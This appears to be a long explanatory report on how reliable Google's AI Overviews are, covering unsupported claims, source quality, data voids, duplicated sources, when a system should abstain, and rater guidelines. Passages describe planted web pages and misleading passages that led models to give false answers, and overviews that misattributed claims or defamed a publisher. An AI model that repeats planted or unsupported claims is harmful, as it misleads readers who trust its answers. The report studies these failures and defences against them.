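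The answers were inconsistent on 32.3% of those pages, or 40.7% when the researchers compared only the words that Google had highlighted. The full answers contradicted each other outright on only 1.8% of pages. They gave different numbers on another 18.7%, and on 11.8% they differed in other ways, such as the conditions they attached or the risks they mentioned.

Some of these differences are harmless. For a question about when babies can start eating cereal, the overview gave an age of around six months, while the snippet listed cereal among the foods a child of seven or eight months can eat, and both can be true. For "how to bring up a newborn baby?", the overview had advice on raising a child, and the snippet had instructions for picking one up.

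Even an outright contradiction could result from a missing condition. According to one overview, feta can be unsafe during pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among the safe dairy foods. Feta made from unpasteurized milk may contain Listeria, bacteria that can cause a miscarriage, so either answer could be right, depending on whether the milk was pasteurized.

When two answers truly conflict, at least one is wrong, so the two boxes' error rates must add up to at least the rate of conflict. If every disagreement in the study were a true conflict and both boxes were equally reliable, each would be wrong at least 16% of the time. If only the outright contradictions count, the minimum falls to about 1%. The actual error rates could be higher, because two boxes that agree can both be wrong. The researchers didn't check the answers against medical advice, so the comparison can't narrow down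 the error rates or show which box was better.

Overviews appeared on 1,272 pages and snippets on only 490, so at equal error rates, searchers would have seen more than twice as many wrong overviews as wrong snippets.

### Cautions, sources and slant

On some other measures, the overviews did slightly better. Hu and colleagues rated 97% of them as highly relevant, compared with 89% of snippets. About 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets advised seeing a doctor or other health professional. The researchers found both rates concerning, but they acknowledge that there is no standard for which questions need such advice. A question such as "How long does baby acne last?" probably doesn't need it. For a set of yes-or-no questions that the researchers reworded to ask whether something was safe or unsafe, 13–21% of overviews and 4–10% of snippets explicitly gave this advice, depending on the wording.

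Business and shopping sites also supplied a larger share of snippets (12%) than of the pages that overviews cited (8%) or of ordinary links (8%). This gap is partly due to the commercial service the researchers used to sort the sites, which files NHS inform, Scotland's public health website, under "business". That site accounts for about 15 of the 59 "commercial" snippets. Without it, the figures are about 9% for snippets and 7% for both overviews and links, a difference that could be due to chance.

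The researchers also rated the credibility of the 144 most common websites. Social media and online shops, the category they rated lowest, made up 17% of the sources in overviews, compared with 35% of ordinary links and 9% of the sources in snippets.

Overviews didn't clearly echo the slant of a question. The researchers compared neutral, positive and negative versions of 118 questions, such as whether a food is "safe" or "unsafe". They found no significant relationship between the wording and whether the answer stressed benefits or harms. Featured snippets, by contrast, had called reptiles both good and bad pets, depending on how the question was worded. A modest effect on Overviews remains possible, because a pattern this strong would arise by chance only about 8% of the time if wording had no effect.

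Google evidently improved the quality of its overviews by hiding some of the worst ones. The code of 157 results pages contained an overview that Google had generated but hidden from the searcher. About 16% of the hidden overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones. Where there was a snippet, 31% of hidden overviews agreed with it, compared with 67% of visible ones. The hidden text often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. A change in what Google hides could therefore make the visible overviews more or less accurate without any change to the model.

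Google has loosened some of these limits. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 11,372 queries in 2024 and 2025. The share of COVID-19 queries that produced an overview rose from about 1% to 66%. Overviews on COVID-19 showed their sources half the time, compared with 92% for other subjects. The researchers attribute the change to President Trump's 2025 order on online speech, but Google changed much else that year, and only 74 of the queries concerned COVID-19.

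### Do the cited pages support the answer?

Google argues that overviews are reliable because its model writes them from web pages. It says they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". Xu and colleagues tested this on the overviews they collected in 2026. They used a language model to split each overview into factual claims and look for each claim in the full text of the cited pages. They checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews this way.

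| What the check found in the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% |
| Support in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Pages that conflicted with each other | 1.4% |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| No mention of the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11% of claims that lacked support. One overview said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would only loop around it. Another said tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentioned. That claim may well be true, so a lack of support doesn't prove an error.

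Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated how well the sources supported the claims. But the researchers didn't collect pages from YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms, which supplied 14% of the citations, so a claim that came only from a video counted as unsupported. If every claim that might have come from such a page did, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5.3%.

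Some pages had also changed before the researchers saved them. In the climate category, which was mostly weather forecasts, only 48% of claims had support, mainly because the forecasts had changed. Even so, 11% compares well with some earlier systems. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of medical answers that found no support for about 30% of a leading system's claims, though the audit used different questions and rules.

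A claim can be fully supported by its source and still be false. The overview about eating rocks would have passed this check because it reported its source accurately. Better sources also wouldn't necessarily make overviews more faithful to those sources. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the credibility of an overview's sources and the share of its claims that were supported. This makes sense if many unsupported claims are introduced when the model writes the overview, because it can misstate the contents of an encyclopedia as easily as those of a blog.

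### How many answers contain an unsupported claim?

The 11% figure is the share of individual claims that lack support, but people read whole answers. Suppose an overview makes ten claims, each with an 89% chance of being supported regardless of whether the others are. The chance that all ten are supported is 0.89 to the tenth power, or about 31%, so the answer has about a 69% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

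Real failures aren't independent, however. The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected made 12.9 claims on average. If failures were independent, only about 22% of overviews of that length would be fully supported, but 41.9% of the collected overviews were. Part of the gap exists because overviews vary in length and short ones have fewer chances to fail. The rest is probably because failures cluster. A model that misreads one page may take several bad claims from it, and an outdated forecast can make the temperature, wind speed and chance of rain all wrong.

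About 58% of the overviews thus contained at least one unsupported claim, and those had two or three each on average. Because unsupported claims cluster, an answer is more likely to have none than the simple calculation suggests, but the answers that do have them contain more. In 64 overviews, none of the claims were supported.

### Right answers with incomplete support

An unsupported detail matters less if the main answer is right. The AI company Oumi tested the accuracy of 4,326 of Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026), 85% were accurate when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% after it switched to Gemini 3. More than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that did not fully support them.

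That last figure is close to the 58% from Xu and colleagues, although the two studies defined support differently. Both are consistent with the main answer usually being right but often coming with details that its links don't support. Fewer than half of the overviews in the Oumi test were both accurate and fully supported.

With Gemini 3, answers became more accurate, but the linked pages more often failed to support them fully. A stronger model may produce more answers from its training and rely less on the pages it retrieves. Readers then get better answers but have more trouble checking them. They may not notice the missing support. Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which adding links increased trust in generated answers even when the links were wrong.

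Google told the Times that the Oumi study had "serious holes". In Popular Science's *Study*, a Google spokesman says that most of the examples were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do", but that remark follows a passage about manipulating overviews, not the accuracy figures. It is still fair to object that test questions may not represent everyday searches, since a system that scores 91% on the test could do better or worse in ordinary use. Google could answer its critics by publishing its own results for a representative sample of searches.

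Popular Science estimated that overviews produce tens of millions of questionable answers an hour. It applied an error rate of about 10% to all of the roughly five trillion searches Google handles in a year, as if every search produced an overview. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found overviews on 51.5% of a sample of real queries, and Xu and colleagues found them on 13.7% of trending ones. With those rates, the same calculation gives between 8 million and 29 million questionable answers an hour, which is still a great many if the test questions are typical.

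The published figures neither support nor disprove Google's claim that overviews are as accurate as snippets. The 91% for overviews is lower than Stone Temple's 97.4% for snippets, but the tests were nine years apart and used different questions. Google also tended to show snippets for questions that suited a short answer.

### Are the sources better or worse?

Researchers disagree even about whether overviews use better sources than the links below them. Xu and colleagues used published quality scores from 0 to 1 and found that the websites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, while first-page results averaged 0.645. The cited sites that were missing from the first page averaged 0.758, also higher than the first-page results. Aral and colleagues found instead that overviews cited fewer highly credible websites and more websites of low credibility than ordinary search did.

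The two teams studied different searches. Aral and colleagues ran a fixed set of queries, two-thirds of them questions, in up to 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. Xu and colleagues ran trending queries, half of them about sports, from Virginia in spring 2026. About 41% of the first-page links in Xu and colleagues' searches led to social media platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, compared with 14% of the citations in overviews. Facebook's quality score is 0.407, so overviews could score higher than those pages largely by citing fewer social media posts.

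The ratings also differed. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of media sources, which covered only about a fifth of the websites in their data, and merged the medium and low categories. Merging them can make overviews look worse even when their average rating is higher. Suppose that 100 ordinary links include 70 highly credible sites, 20 medium and 10 low, while 100 citations in overviews include 65, 33 and 2. The merged category grows from 30 to 35, but if a high rating counts as 1, a medium one as 0.5 and a low one as 0, the average rises from 0.80 to 0.815.

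Grossman and colleagues used the same ratings for searches about American politicians and found a very small difference. Sites of medium or low credibility made up 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews and 10.6% in ordinary results, while sites with the lowest rating made up only 0.5% and 0.2%, respectively. On current evidence, the average quality of sources differs less between overviews and links than either headline finding suggests.

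The studies also conflict on whether overviews favor popular websites. Aral and colleagues found that overviews favored the thousand most popular sites. Grossman and colleagues found that a top-thousand site was the first source in 40% of overviews, compared with 53% of ordinary results pages. The two studies used different popularity lists, which may explain some of the conflict.

They also found that overviews were less likely than ordinary results to cite websites that block Google-Extended. Publishers block it to keep their pages out of Gemini's training data and its chatbot's answers, but Google says this has no effect on overviews. Reuters, the BBC and the journal Nature all block it. Something other than the block may explain the pattern, though. In searches about politicians, overviews cited The New York Times, which also blocks Google-Extended, more often than ordinary results did.

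It is clearer that overviews and links rely on different pages. Grossman and colleagues compared the two for 7,439 queries in December 2025 that returned both. They measured an average overlap of 0.18, on a scale from 0 (no shared pages) to 1 (identical lists). Two lists of nine pages with that overlap would share two or three. Xu and colleagues found that about 70% of the websites cited in overviews also appeared on the first page of results. That figure is not directly comparable, because they compared whole websites rather than pages and recorded about 41 links on each results page, compared with about nine in the other study.

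The same question can also return different sources. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same search twice at the same moment, the overlap between the two runs was 0.66 for overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. Small edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's", affected the sources of overviews much more than the ranking of links, and when the sources changed, the text tended to change too. A study that runs each query once therefore tests only one of several answers that people might see.

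Averages can also hide a single source that causes an error. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an overview stated that Paul had won. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained the claim. Facebook was the second most cited source in the Oumi test. Inaccurate answers cited it 7% of the time and accurate ones 5%, so avoiding Facebook would not have prevented most of the errors.

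### True facts about the wrong company

A model can also create an error by combining accurate pages. Suppose two lawn care companies have the same name, one in Ohio and one in Yorkshire. A court has fined the Yorkshire company for spilling herbicide into a river. In a list of links, the addresses and descriptions would probably show that there are two companies, but a generated answer might say that the Ohio company paid the fine. Checking each claim separately could miss the mistake, because one cited page confirms that a company of that name is in Ohio and another confirms that a company of that name paid a fine.

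Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this "entity conflation". It may have happened to one of two German publishers that sued Google after AI Overviews linked them to scams. According to the judgment by LG München I (2026), Munich's regional civil court, Overviews falsely said that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, often changed its name, and sent unexpected bills for "company entries" or "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls. The publisher runs 12 imprints and sells their publications online. A business directory seems more likely to send bills for company entries, so the system may have confused the publisher with another firm.

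On May 28, 2026, the court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the order as a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The court held that overviews use their own wording and contain claims found in no source. It added that people harmed by false answers would have no remedy if the law treated overviews like search results.

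Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to DW, the court rejected this because the overview was "a self-contained statement" that gave readers no sign of being unreliable. Pew's finding that people followed a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits supports the court's view.

Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). By late October, according to Forrester, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech. These rulings don't show how often overviews defame anyone, but they reflect a real difference between the formats. A generated answer can be the first place a false accusation appears, whereas a link or featured snippet can only spread one that someone has already published.

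### Missing conditions in health advice

Health answers can go wrong similarly when a model attaches a finding to the wrong group. Aral and colleagues recount an example from University of Washington researchers. Google's AI results included the claim that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection, but the study behind it had found the higher risk in women who decided against an abortion.

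Other answers mislead by leaving something out. In the study by Hu and colleagues, one overview said that it was generally safe for a baby to sleep with a pacifier. The snippet on the same page added that breastfed babies should wait until they are at least three or four weeks old and feeding well. For ice cream during pregnancy, the overview's advice was more careful. It warned about unpasteurized milk and raw eggs, while the snippet recommended enjoying ice cream like any other sugary treat.

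Grossman and colleagues point to an article in The Guardian about dangerously inaccurate overviews on health questions. Like the collections of bad snippets, this reporting shows that serious errors occur but not how common they are. Xu and colleagues found that health overviews were the best supported of any subject, with the cited pages backing 94.8% of their claims. Both findings can be right, because the researchers checked only the claims that an overview made. If an overview leaves out the warning about unpasteurized milk, the cited pages can still support every claim it makes.

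## What should a system do when its sources are weak?

A search engine that ranks links only has to put the best page first, however bad that page is, but a system that writes an answer also has to decide whether the pages justify one. The system has more information than its readers do, because it can compare the retrieved pages, their ages and their sites' records before writing.

### Signs of weak evidence

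The clearest sign of a data void is a shortage of relevant pages. Other signs are low site quality and conspiracy terms in the query, both of which made Google's low-quality banner more likely. Robertson and colleagues also found that the banner was less likely when Google estimated that more pages matched, or when the results included higher-traffic sites or more news sites. These patterns show what Google's system probably responded to, but they are a rougher guide to which answers are false, especially since the banner appeared inconsistently on similar results.

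Each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation. A few thin pages about Harrold-Oklaunion were accurate. If every page that uses a phrase dates from the past week, someone may have planted them, or they may be about a recent event such as an earthquake. Conversely, a topic can look well covered when sellers dominate it. A search for dental office software, for example, may return plenty of well-made pages that all come from companies selling it. To notice that, a system has to consider who wrote the pages as well as how many there are.

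Good pages don't help if the question itself contains a false premise, as with the featured snippet about Snoopy and Lincoln. The hardest sign of weak sources to spot is a single origin behind many pages, because the copies look like independent agreement.

### When is an answer worth giving?

Suppose a correct answer has value b to the reader, a wrong one does harm c, and no answer has value zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected value is pb − (1 − p)c, which is positive only when p exceeds c/(b + c). When b and c are equal, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If b is 1 and c is 9, which might be reasonable for a herbicide dose, it should answer only when p exceeds 90%.

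*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for scoring tests. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and the penalty for a mistake is t/(1 − t) points. When t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

Always showing the best available page amounts to setting c at zero. That was easier to defend for a list of links, because readers still had to choose what to believe. If the best page about a rare weed had a 40% chance of giving the right dose, it would still rank first, but an answer based on it would be worth 0.4 − 5.4, or −5.

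The bar for answering also depends on what the reader gets instead of an answer. If a list of good links is worth 0.5, the bar in this example rises from 90% to 95%. In a data void, however, the links may have negative value because they lead to the same planted pages.

A system can apply the rule only if it can estimate its own chance of being right, which is difficult. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model to follow whatever accuracy target the user put in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of answers the model withheld rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the rest rose from 68% to 81%, which was still below the 90% users had asked for.

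### Five pages, or one page five times?

How a system counts its sources can determine whether it is confident enough to answer. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance of being true. Each page that supports it triples the odds, because such a page is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent pages triple the odds five times, which multiplies them by 243. The odds are then 27 to 1, a probability of 96%, so the system should answer.

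If four of the pages are copies of the fifth, they add no evidence, so the odds rise only to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A system that counts the copies as independent pages will instead calculate a probability of 96%.

Many reports are neither fully independent nor exact copies, such as those from two newspapers that interview the same official but ask different questions. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates what such reports are worth when each has a 65% chance of being right. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are exact copies.

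The researchers then gave language models sets of six reports and told them exactly how the reports depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three copies as 2.9 reports.

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when their errors were unrelated. In the second case, the two stronger models also went from nearly perfect estimates to being typically about 21 percentage points off, because they ignored reports that contained real evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a more careful practice among reviewers of medical research, who count a clinical trial as one study however many papers it produces but keep the useful information from each paper.

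A search system first has to work out how web pages depend on each other, because the pages don't come with that information. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared the wording of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most copying is ordinary business. In a sample of 150 matches, 114 were news agency stories, syndicated pieces or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches, caused by text such as login notices.

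They also used false claims about people who don't exist to test whether models mistake copies of a claim for independent confirmation. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
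| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Copies of a report made the two smaller models much more likely to accept its claim, and telling those models about the copying made no clear difference. The increases for the Gemini models could be due to chance, but Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report anyway. Acceptance didn't always rise with more copies, and with ten it fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested heavily discounted exact repeats, so this weakness varies by model.

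Removing the copies before the model reads anything is a more dependable defense. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of real articles. When they showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, the share of copied false claims it accepted fell from around 60% to 9%. Phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama accepted 10 points fewer.

This defense is weaker against rewriting, which is how Ray thinks automated websites spread the invented Google update. Three language models each rewrote 200 articles, and comparing the wording caught none of them. The researchers therefore also checked whether a later report names any people, places or organizations that the earlier one doesn't. With this test, phi4 accepted 14% of lies in rewritten articles, but 34% when the rewriter also invented new details. The test also recognized only 17% of the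 reports that real news outlets had based on a shared source. Neither method can catch outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other.

Readers are unlikely to make up for a system's failure to notice copies. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022) describes research in which people judged five articles that all cited one source to be about as credible as five that cited different sources. They did so even when researchers told them to pay attention to the sources.

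### Is the answer in the pages?

A page can be independent, reliable and on the right subject but still not answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because Texas has a Paris too. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

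A sufficient text can still be false, like the satirical article about eating rocks. The definition is useful because a system can apply it without knowing the right answer. A Gemini model that did so matched human judgments in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

The researchers also found that models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Much of this drop is desirable, since the text often contained the answer, but the models still gave many wrong answers when it didn't.

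Refusing to answer whenever the text is insufficient would also discard correct answers. The models were right in 35–62% of those cases, often because they had learned the answer in training or made a lucky guess. An answer with a 62% chance of being right is worth giving if a mistake does no more harm than a correct answer does good, but not if the stakes require 90% certainty. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2–10%.

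Telling a model to abstain often doesn't work. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions that the passages didn't answer, and some refused more than a quarter of those that the passages did. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) attributes such failures to training that rewards answers and never shows a model when to withhold one.

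Chen and colleagues built a separate check that runs before the model answers. It tests whether the retrieved passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates them sufficient together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient case, it ranked the sufficient one higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading model asked directly. The check takes about 37 milliseconds, so a search engine could plausibly run it on every query.

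Some models do abstain when the evidence is completely missing. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) removed every passage containing the answer, and three small models instructed to abstain answered at most 3% of the questions. Chen's models probably did worse because their passages often contained part of the answer.

Setiawan then gave the models one passage that supported a wrong answer. For a question about who sang a certain song, for example, he changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer". The models now answered 42% of the questions, and gave the planted answer in 63% of those cases. An instruction to abstain when information is missing can't protect against a planted page, because nothing appears to be missing.

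### What should happen when sources disagree?

A false page that looks complete may still contradict other pages or the model's own knowledge. Setiawan tested a check that withheld the answer if it conflicted with one the model gave confidently from memory. This reduced answers based on the misleading passages from 42% to 13%, but also blocked many correct answers. The check would presumably also withhold answers based on any fact that had changed since the model's training. It can't catch an error that matches the model's own knowledge, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models are especially likely to accept a source's mistake when it matches a wrong answer they already treat as plausible.

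How a system should handle conflicting pages depends on why they conflict. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) examined the search results for 458 queries and found differences between sources in 297 of them. In 115 cases the sources gave compatible answers, such as statements about whether public transportation is faster in different cities, and a system should combine them. Another 115 involved disagreements over opinions or research, which a system should describe neutrally. In 62 cases some pages were out of date, so a system should use the newest information.

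Only five of the conflicts came from misinformation, and the researchers suggest that search engines keep most of it out of the top results. That is reassuring about ordinary searches, but the study's queries came from existing test sets and probably included few data voids.

When sources conflict, a system should report the conflict, but many models pick a side. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on contradictory facts about invented people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers and newspapers to individuals, but repeating the less trusted source's claim could reverse this preference. Most models rarely chose "can't be answered" when given that option, although nothing in the material could settle the question.

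Stronger models may do better. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction and withheld its answer, while many other models relied on one source. But Claude also often withheld answers when the evidence was good enough.

### Four possible responses

When its sources are too weak, a system can withhold the answer. This avoids repeating a false claim, but it doesn't tell readers that the evidence was poor. Google shows no overview on many ordinary searches, so readers can't infer weak evidence from a missing one.

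Showing only links works well when good pages exist but the system can't reconcile them. It works badly in a data void, where readers may adopt whatever view most of the results support, as in the medical experiments.

The system can also describe the evidence. For "creeping turf syndrome", it could say that the only page using the term comes from a company that sells a treatment for it, and that it found no independent source. The system can be 99% certain of that statement even if the company's claim has only a 25% chance of being true, so the statement can meet a confidence threshold that the claim doesn't. This seems the best response to most data voids, but it isn't yet common. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, only about a quarter of the answers that used planted pages came with a warning. The description also has to be specific, because vague warnings can make people doubt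 accurate results too. It has to count copies of the same page as one source, since "Five websites report this" would be worse than no description if all five had copied the same page.

A question with a false premise needs a correction. If a user asks how many eggs tigers lay, the system should reply that tigers don't lay eggs and usually have two to four cubs. But a correction can also be wrong, so it needs good evidence like any other answer. That evidence is easy to find for tigers and much harder to find for a claim that nobody has bothered to deny. In those cases, the system has to judge whether the lack of sources is itself evidence against the claim. A name missing from a team's roster is strong evidence that the person doesn't play for the team, because a roster lists nearly all the players, but failing to find a web page about a rare weed is very weak evidence that the weed doesn't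 exist.

Searching the web can make models slightly worse at rejecting false premises. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions like the one about tigers. The models declined to give a direct answer 70% of the time without search and 61% with it. One small model accounts for most of this drop, and the average for the other eight fell from 68% to 64%.

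The retrieved documents made a bigger difference. Models abstained from answering unanswerable questions less than 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support an answer, but at least 89% of the time when every relevant document indicated that there was none. Documents indicating that a question had no answer were scarce, however, because people write mostly about what they know. When the researchers added ten of them for each question, abstention rose only from 50% to 54%, perhaps because the new documents ranked too low. Low ranking is also an obstacle for a museum or university that tries to fill a data void.

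### Google's restrictions after May 2024

After the advice about rocks and glue, Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews. It changed the system to better detect nonsensical queries that shouldn't get an overview, and limited the use of satire and of user posts that might give misleading advice. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they hadn't proved helpful. It added further limits for health, and said it already aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

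All of these measures either hide the overview or remove certain kinds of pages from it, but none shows the reader that the evidence is weak.

Google didn't publish any measurement of how well the changes worked, and the outside evidence is indirect. The hidden overviews that Hu and colleagues examined were worse than the visible ones, so Google's systems seem to catch some of the worst answers. But the false report of Jake Paul's victory got through in December 2025, although the limits on satire, user posts and news should arguably each have stopped it. The invented traffic officer with the Hula-Hoop also got through in 2026. The health limits have also loosened, at least for COVID-19. Nobody outside Google can say how many errors the changes prevented without a representative sample of overviews from before and after them.

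### What caution costs

Any system that withholds weak answers will also withhold some good ones. Xie and colleagues found that giving models examples of when to abstain raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 50% to 63%, while correct answers to the other questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. That trade looks excellent because half of their questions were unanswerable. If only 50 of every 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the examples would prevent about 7 wrong answers and lose about 17 correct ones. That would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at least 2.6 times as much harm as a correct one did good, which is probably true of herbicide doses but not of film release dates.

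A system that declines to answer when its sources are weak would mostly withhold answers from people with unusual questions. Someone asking about a rare disease, a small town or a subject with few pages in their language will often find only a few pages from little-known sites, just as they would in a data void. These people also have the fewest other places to look.

Judging pages by their site's reputation favors established outlets. The models Schuster and colleagues tested preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Reputation is often useful evidence, but the San Antonio Express and a few blogs covered the Antifa rumor about Sutherland Springs well before The Washington Post corrected it. Manipulators can also exploit this preference. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, Gemini picked up planted pages far more often from an established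 site than from new ones.

False alarms are most likely during real emergencies, because the first reports of an earthquake are few, recent and mostly copied from one source. A system that always waited for several independent sources would withhold true and urgent information. By the odds calculation, one reliable source can be enough. Raising a claim's probability from 10% to 90% takes evidence that multiplies its odds by 81. Four independent pages that each triple the odds would do that, but so could one report from a seismology agency that rarely makes mistakes.

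Giving no answer can also do harm in an emergency, such as when someone asks whether to leave an area near a wildfire. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −9 and no answer −4, the system needs to be only 50% confident to answer, compared with 90% if no answer scored 0. A system with one credible report should then pass it on, say where it came from and when, and tell the reader that nobody else has confirmed it yet.

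## How should these systems be trained and tested?

A language model is unlikely to learn to describe weak evidence unless its developers reward it for doing so. They usually reward answers that people prefer or correct answers to test questions. Both methods can favor an answer that sounds complete over an accurate statement that the evidence is poor.

### How people rate search results

Google's quality raters follow more than 180 pages of instructions. According to Google (2023), the ratings don't directly influence ranking. They help the company measure how well its systems work and supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results.

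Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) set out two main judgments for raters. The first, page quality, is how well a page achieves its purpose, whatever the query. Standards are strictest for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could seriously harm society or people's health, finances or safety. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly qualify, a weather forecast may, and music award winners probably don't. The second, "Needs Met", is how well a result serves the person who typed the query, on a scale from "Fully Meets" to "Fails to Meet".

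Rating a page's quality separately from how well the result meets the user's need can catch an error that was common in featured snippets. In one of Google's examples, someone asks how many octaves a guitar has, and a box gives the number for a piano. The source is a good page about pianos, so it gets a medium to high quality rating, but the box fails to meet the user's need.

Raters also judge generated answers. Haynes (2025) noticed that the September 2025 edition of Google's rater guidelines added three examples with AI Overviews. One "slightly meets" the user's need and the other two fail to meet it. Google called the update minor and said its overall guidance had not changed, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

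An honest answer about a data void could get a low rating under these rules. If someone wants a specific fact, a result without it must get "Fails to Meet". Google gives the same rating to a page about the running time of the film *Oppenheimer* that only quotes an actor who thinks "it's almost three hours", because his uncertainty gives the reader little confidence. That is fair for a film with a published running time, but a rater who applied the same reasoning to "creeping turf syndrome" might prefer the herbicide company's confident description to a statement that no independent source uses the term.

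Google's guidelines do allow for corrections. For the query "who is hitler's daughter", they give a failing rating to a page that names Angela Merkel and suggest that a better result might confirm that Hitler had no children. They also say that some queries have no very helpful results because nobody has published any.

The harder problem is that raters often can't check the answer. Before giving a fact the top rating, they must confirm that it is accurate and that it matches expert consensus where one exists. In a data void, there may be no expert opinion to find, and a rater who searches for one may find the planted pages instead. For some tasks, Google tells raters to judge only the content of a box and not to open the pages it links to. This is realistic, since most searchers don't open them either, but it means raters will miss the same errors they do.

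### Useful answers with poor citations

An early study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), showed that how useful an answer seems can differ greatly from how well its claims are supported. The study put 1,450 queries to four systems in February and March 2023. Its 34 raters first scored how fluent and useful each answer seemed, then checked its citations.

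| System | Citations that supported their sentence | Sentences with full support | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

YouChat's answers seemed the most useful, although their citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine. Usefulness and citation accuracy had a nearly perfect negative correlation (−0.96), but this is based on the averages of only four systems, whose usefulness scores differed by less than 0.3 points.

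The raters may also have been right to mark down some well-cited answers. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources. The citations were accurate, but the answer was about the wrong subject. Liu and colleagues think such copying explains the correlation. Rewarding only citation accuracy would therefore encourage irrelevant quotation, but a developer who went by apparent usefulness alone would have picked YouChat.

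These systems are now old, and later tests of AI Overviews suggest that cited sources now probably support more of the claims in an answer. The problem with the reward remains, because people still judge most answers without opening the sources.

### What preference training rewards

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they will choose. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so it can pick up any bias in the people's choices or in the reward model's predictions.

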